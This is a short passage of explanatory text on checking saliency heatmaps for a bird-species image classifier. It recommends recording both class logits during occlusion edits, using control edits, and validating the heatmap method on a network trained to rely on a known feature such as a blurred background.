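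Recording the logits of both classes helps with any of these edits, because covering a gull's beak, for example, may lower both logits by the same amount and leave the choice between the species unchanged. An edit of the same size elsewhere in the image shows how much the classifier reacts to any unfamiliar change.

Zhou and colleagues also recommend first testing the heatmap method on a similar network trained so that it has to use a known feature, such as a blurred background. If the method fails to mark the blurred background there, its failure to mark one in the real classifier's heatmaps is no evidence that the classifier ignores it.
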